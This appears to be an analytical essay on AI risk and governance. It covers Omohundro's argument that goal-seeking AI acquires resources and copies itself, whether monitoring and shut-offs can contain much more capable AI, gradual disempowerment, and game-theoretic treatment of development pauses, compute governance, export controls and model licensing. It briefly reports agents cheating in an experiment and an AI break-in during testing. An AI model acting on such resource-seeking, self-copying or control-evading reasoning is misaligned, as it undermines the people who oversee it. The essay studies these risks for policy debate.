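The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that more resources help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal effectively will tend to acquire them unless its designers prevent it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement from Self-Aware Systems, argues that even a chess robot has a reason to get money, because it could buy chess books and hire tutors. The robot also has a reason to spread copies of itself, so that losing one matters less.

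Omohundro's argument describes an agent that consistently pursues a fixed goal, and it is not clear that language models do this. Mueller would do better to make this point than to argue about prices. Developers can also give a system a small task, a budget and a deadline, although they then have to make sure it keeps to them.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also doubt that AGI is a useful threshold, develop a similar argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate capability, which they expect to keep growing, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think people can stop very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and suggest ordinary engineering methods such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving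 each system only the access it needs.

This position is stronger than Mueller's because it does not depend on AI ceasing to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero.

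The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that caution will slow the spread of AI and that controls will contain much more capable systems. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, argues that the least careful users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also notes that after an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", its developer took it down but soon restored it. The group accepts that controls work on AI near the human level, but thinks ordinary cybersecurity would fail against a much more capable system, much as a good password does not stop a determined intelligence agency. It also objects to setting speculative risks aside, recalling that people dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

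Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this critique mostly doesn't address their argument. The AI Futures Project's case relies on AI improving itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better design would not remove them. For example, a law that requires a human signature still applies however capable the software becomes.

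That is true only while people enforce the law and the software cannot get around it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for the idea that systems can earn trust gradually, because it happened during testing. But it was far from a catastrophe, and better isolation might have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for a hospital or a bank, which can refuse to install a system it does not trust. It is less convincing for the companies that build AI, because they have to run each new system before anyone knows how it behaves.

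### Resistance and gradual disempowerment

Mueller's last objection is that a machine seeking control would face opposition from other AI systems and from people with armies, laws and money. The other AI systems may help less than he expects, since the agents that objected to cheating in the DeepMind experiment could not stop it. Copies of the same model are also likely to share its faults. Organised people are a more serious obstacle, at least if they can recognise the threat.

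Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without such a fight, even if no single machine becomes all-powerful or seeks power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up about 70%. States need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights.

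If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People might stay rich for a while and lose only their influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Mueller expects rising prices to restrain a machine, but in this scenario they harm people, and the competition he favours pushes companies to hand control to AI.

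The theory depends on AI replacing most human work, including physical work, so Lee's doubts about robots apply here too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects AI to provoke conflict early, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and this could slow or reverse the process.

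This supports Mueller's view that people would resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Strikes and tax revolts put pressure on employers and governments that need the labor and the taxes, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, while people still do most of the work. Mueller's argument gives a reason to expect opposition but does not show that it would come soon enough.

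### States, weapons and catastrophe without AGI

Mueller thinks the greatest dangers from AI are states competing for military power and people using AI to carry out chemical or biological attacks. His concern about states fits his long-standing distrust of governments.

His ranking allows for catastrophe without AGI. A war fought with AI-guided weapons or an engineered disease could kill millions of people, and neither requires a machine with general intelligence or goals of its own. On the other side of the debate, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that AI can threaten national security without qualifying as AGI, and that policy should focus on specific abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research.

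Mueller's arguments against omnipotence give little reassurance about states. A state already has weapons, power stations and supply chains, and it can seize resources without paying the market price. Resistance from rivals may increase the danger, because rivals respond to one another in an arms race. If armies come to need fewer soldiers, governments also lose one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues identify for heeding their citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute does not address these concerns, because it explicitly excludes military AI.

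The limits matter more for a small group planning a biological attack. Even with a chatbot's instructions, the group still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and each of these needs gives the authorities a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend screening purchases of dangerous materials. Whether or not AGI is a myth, the safety this provides depends on how thorough the screening is and how much of the remaining work AI makes easier.

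## The case against pauses, model licensing and a global AI agency

Screening purchases of dangerous materials fits Mueller's preference for rules about particular uses. He objects to broader proposals, above all a pause in frontier development, government licences for models, and a global agency to oversee them. In the abstract of a conference paper, he argued that plans to "govern AI" are often infeasible or centralise power so much that they could backfire on the people proposing them.

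### Why states might break a pause

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, called on developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research and existing products could continue, but no major developer paused.

Anthropic revived the idea of a pause on June 4, 2026. Worried about recursive self-improvement, it argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

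The Internet Governance Project replied with a passage from Mueller's article in *Telecommunications Policy*. A moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. Mueller doubts that rivals such as the US, China and Russia trust each other enough to stop, or would let foreigners inspect their advanced hardware and software. Each would gain by carrying on while the others paused. Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a large and powerful state to comply. Mueller argues that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

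The incentive to cheat has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also applies to the labs. The table illustrates the dilemma with two states and invented payoffs. Each cell lists State A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
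| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

An agreement could change this by punishing cheats. If inspectors detect a cheat with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, a state that secretly continues while the other pauses can expect 4 − *pF*. Cheating brings no advantage once *pF* is at least 1. The penalty must therefore be at least 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and at least 10 if they catch one in ten. Mueller's objection amounts to the claim that *F* is close to zero for a country like the US or China, in which case even perfect inspection would not help.

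However, the other state can punish cheating without any world police by resuming its own development. The state that cheated would then get 1 instead of 3 in the next period. That loss of 2 is enough to deter cheating if inspectors catch at least half of all violations and states care about the next period as much as the current one. The threat fails if a short head start would give the cheating state a decisive lead. But in its work on export controls, the IGP denies that the AI race has a finish line that brings the winner ultimate power. If that is right, a head start is worth less and a pause is easier to sustain than Mueller suggests. His objection is stronger as a claim about what governments believe, and he does call the advantages of leading "alleged".

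Governments might also come to fear the technology itself. Suppose the danger of losing control cuts the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2. If one state pauses, the other now does better by pausing too, because it gets 3 instead of 2, so a joint pause is stable without any penalty. But a joint race is also stable, because a state that expects the other to continue still gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Each government would need good evidence that the other had stopped.

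So whether a pause could work depends partly on whether self-improving AI could escape control, which is disputed. Mueller thinks it could not, and he therefore sees little reason for the parties to keep to a pause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* also predicts that a freeze would collapse as soon as one party suspected another of defecting. It favors restraints that benefit each party whatever the others do, starting with human control over lethal force. Such restraints would not depend on trust, but a military that expects to win with faster autonomous weapons may not see the benefit of keeping humans in control.

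### What AI companies and their staff have proposed

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party confirming that everyone else had done the same.

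In a September statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Mueller's point about enforcement is weaker against this proposal, because the US government can punish an American company that breaks the rules, though it has much less power over a Chinese one.

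In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is roughly right, a single company can delay those capabilities very little by pausing one part of its work, which supports the IGP's view that a useful slowdown would have to be collective.

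### Compute governance and chip export controls

Most plans for checking a pause rely on compute governance, the monitoring or restriction of the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. These are easier to track than data and software, which are easy to copy and hide. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a large data centre is visible from space and uses a lot of electricity. At the Internet Governance Project's 2024 workshop, the researcher Lennart Heim explained how control over the distribution of computing power could give a central authority influence over which AI systems developers build. The IGP answered that computing power had grown exponentially for more than 50 years, and that until recently everyone had considered this a good thing. That is a fair reply to fears about computing power in general, but Heim's proposal concerns the largest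 concentrations of it.

A more serious problem is that developers might not need one large data centre. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that newer methods could let a determined developer train across many smaller sites and escape rules that cover only large clusters. Rahman concludes that regulators could restore effective monitoring by combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

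This partly confirms Mueller's warning about surveillance, because governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards and inspect private buildings. But a registry of specialised AI chips would leave out nearly all of the world's phones, laptops and office servers. The monitoring would be intrusive for a fairly small industry, and it would become the general surveillance he describes only if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

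The US already restricts chips for a different purpose, to keep China behind. In January 2026 the Trump administration moved from presuming that it would deny export licences for advanced chips to reviewing them case by case, while members of Congress put forward several bills to tighten the controls. The Internet Governance Project (2026) opposes these controls. It argues that they cost American companies sales and push China to become self-sufficient, and gives several kinds of evidence:

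- Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. It was below 15% before the controls.
- Chinese companies use chips abroad. By March 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.
- Federal Reserve economists estimated that export controls since 2010 had cut the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese targets.
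- More efficient models, such as DeepSeek's, need less computing power.

The market-value figures show what the controls cost shareholders, but not how much computing power China would have had without the controls, which is what supporters care about. The Cipher Brief quotes one supporter who says that even with the present level of smuggling, the controls make China's AI development considerably more expensive. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power is incoherent. The IGP relies heavily on Huang's arguments, although it acknowledges that Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more moderately that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The IGP accepts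 that China still faces some bottlenecks. The evidence therefore suggests that the controls delay China at a growing cost, but gives little indication of how long the delay lasts.

### The charge that labs want both a race and a slowdown

In *Colliding AI Governance Narratives*, the Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two narratives that have driven AI policy. In one, AI might escape human control, so countries should slow down together, while in the other, the US is racing China and should speed up. The IGP accuses the leading labs of believing both. Anthropic's leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", which would require cooperation with China, while the company wanted to deny China advanced chips and accused Chinese firms of illicitly using American models to train their own. The IGP prefers a third narrative, in which AI is one part of a global digital economy that markets already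 constrain, and American and Chinese companies depend on each other.

The charge of incoherence is too strong. In the table above, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race, and a joint race to pausing alone. A company can hold the same preferences and, without contradicting itself, compete hard until it gets an agreement. It might also argue that a lead over China gives American developers room to slow down.

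Export controls do conflict with compute governance in practice, though. Compute governance works best while a few suppliers make all the advanced chips, and export controls give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor. The controls may also make China less willing to let those inspectors in.

### Model licensing and the US controls of 2026

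Model licensing would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a licensing agency in 2023. A 2024 Brookings commentary criticized licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, but recommended technical standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them.

In 2026, the US government came close to licensing AI models without passing a law. On June 2, two months after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to design a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier proposal had set the period at 90 days. The order includes an explicit provision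 that it not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which kept both models offline until June 30. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. In early August it reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

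The IGP concluded that the government had done "exactly what the EO promised not to do". It relayed critics' complaints that no large lab could risk refusing a "voluntary" review, and that the process had no written standards and no appeal. Others with quite different politics agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration itself, knew the requirements for approval.

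The IGP worries more that security agencies would treat AI as a weapon. It notes that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians so that it could keep spying. The comparison fits in one respect, because software that finds security flaws, like encryption, helps ordinary users protect themselves. But strong encryption mainly protects its user, while a model like Mythos can also break into other people's computers.

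These events support the IGP's distrust of officials with broad discretion, but most of the complaints concern secrecy and arbitrary decisions, which a law could reduce. The Center for American Progress, for instance, wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Amodei argued for such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, the month the government blocked his company's models. According to the summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan 2026), independent assessors would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block or reverse the release of any model found to pose an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei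 compares this to aviation, where regulators test an aircraft before it carries passengers and ground it if it fails. The comparison depends on model tests being as reliable as aircraft tests, and Strait's warning that developers can game model evaluations applies here too.

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

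| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

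The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing in the usual sense. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Even a well-written law would leave two of the IGP's concerns unresolved. First, the new regulator would belong to the department that imposed the June controls, so its independence would matter a great deal. Second, the United States could not use licensing to recall a foreign model that anyone can download. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. Strict American rules might lead more customers to choose such models. Licensing, like Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview, would therefore provide extra time only while closed models stay ahead.

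### A global AI agency

National licences do not apply abroad, which is one reason to want an international body. In spring 2023 the idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that few experts had examined how rivalry between states would limit such institutions. Guterres again called for a global system at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings, however, saw a widening divide between the US and China in that summer's meetings.

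In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a call for stronger controls on AI, signed by the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries. According to Komaitis, the signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also propose exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

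The IGP doubts that rival states would join an international body with real power, partly because of its own experience. It once promoted a neutral international organisation for cyber attribution (identifying who carried out a cyberattack). It learned that the hard part was getting governments to commit, and that "knowing what needs to be done is not the obstacle". Commitment was especially hard to get if governments had to share data or give up an advantage.

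It is unusually hard to persuade governments to support a body that publicly accuses them of cyberattacks, so this one failure does not show that every agency would fail. Ryan points out that the IAEA's safeguards and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were designed for rivals as well as friends. He criticises Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies because the coalition could not inspect the countries it excluded. He also acknowledges that in 2001 the US walked away from a decade of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, which supports the IGP's argument.

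The nuclear comparison is also weak because an AI agency would have to inspect the US and China, the two countries with the most advanced models and the most to hide. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers accept inspections largely on their own terms.

Komaitis proposes a more modest alternative, again based on the history of the internet. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, the US set up a coordination centre for security incidents. Other countries and companies then created their own teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them. Komaitis wants national AI safety institutes to develop the same way. They would test models, share methods and incident reports, and accredit one another so that companies could trust them with access to sensitive systems.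 An evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and researchers in Nairobi might notice problems with local languages or public services that others would miss.

This plan keeps much of what the IGP likes about decentralised governance, and it requires less of governments than an attribution body did, because the institutes would report on models rather than on other governments' spies. But governments would have to require the testing, which goes beyond Mueller's rules for particular uses. If the institutes found a dangerous model, they would also have to rely on the developer or its government to hold it back, just as FIRST's members can warn each other about an attack but have no authority over the attacker.
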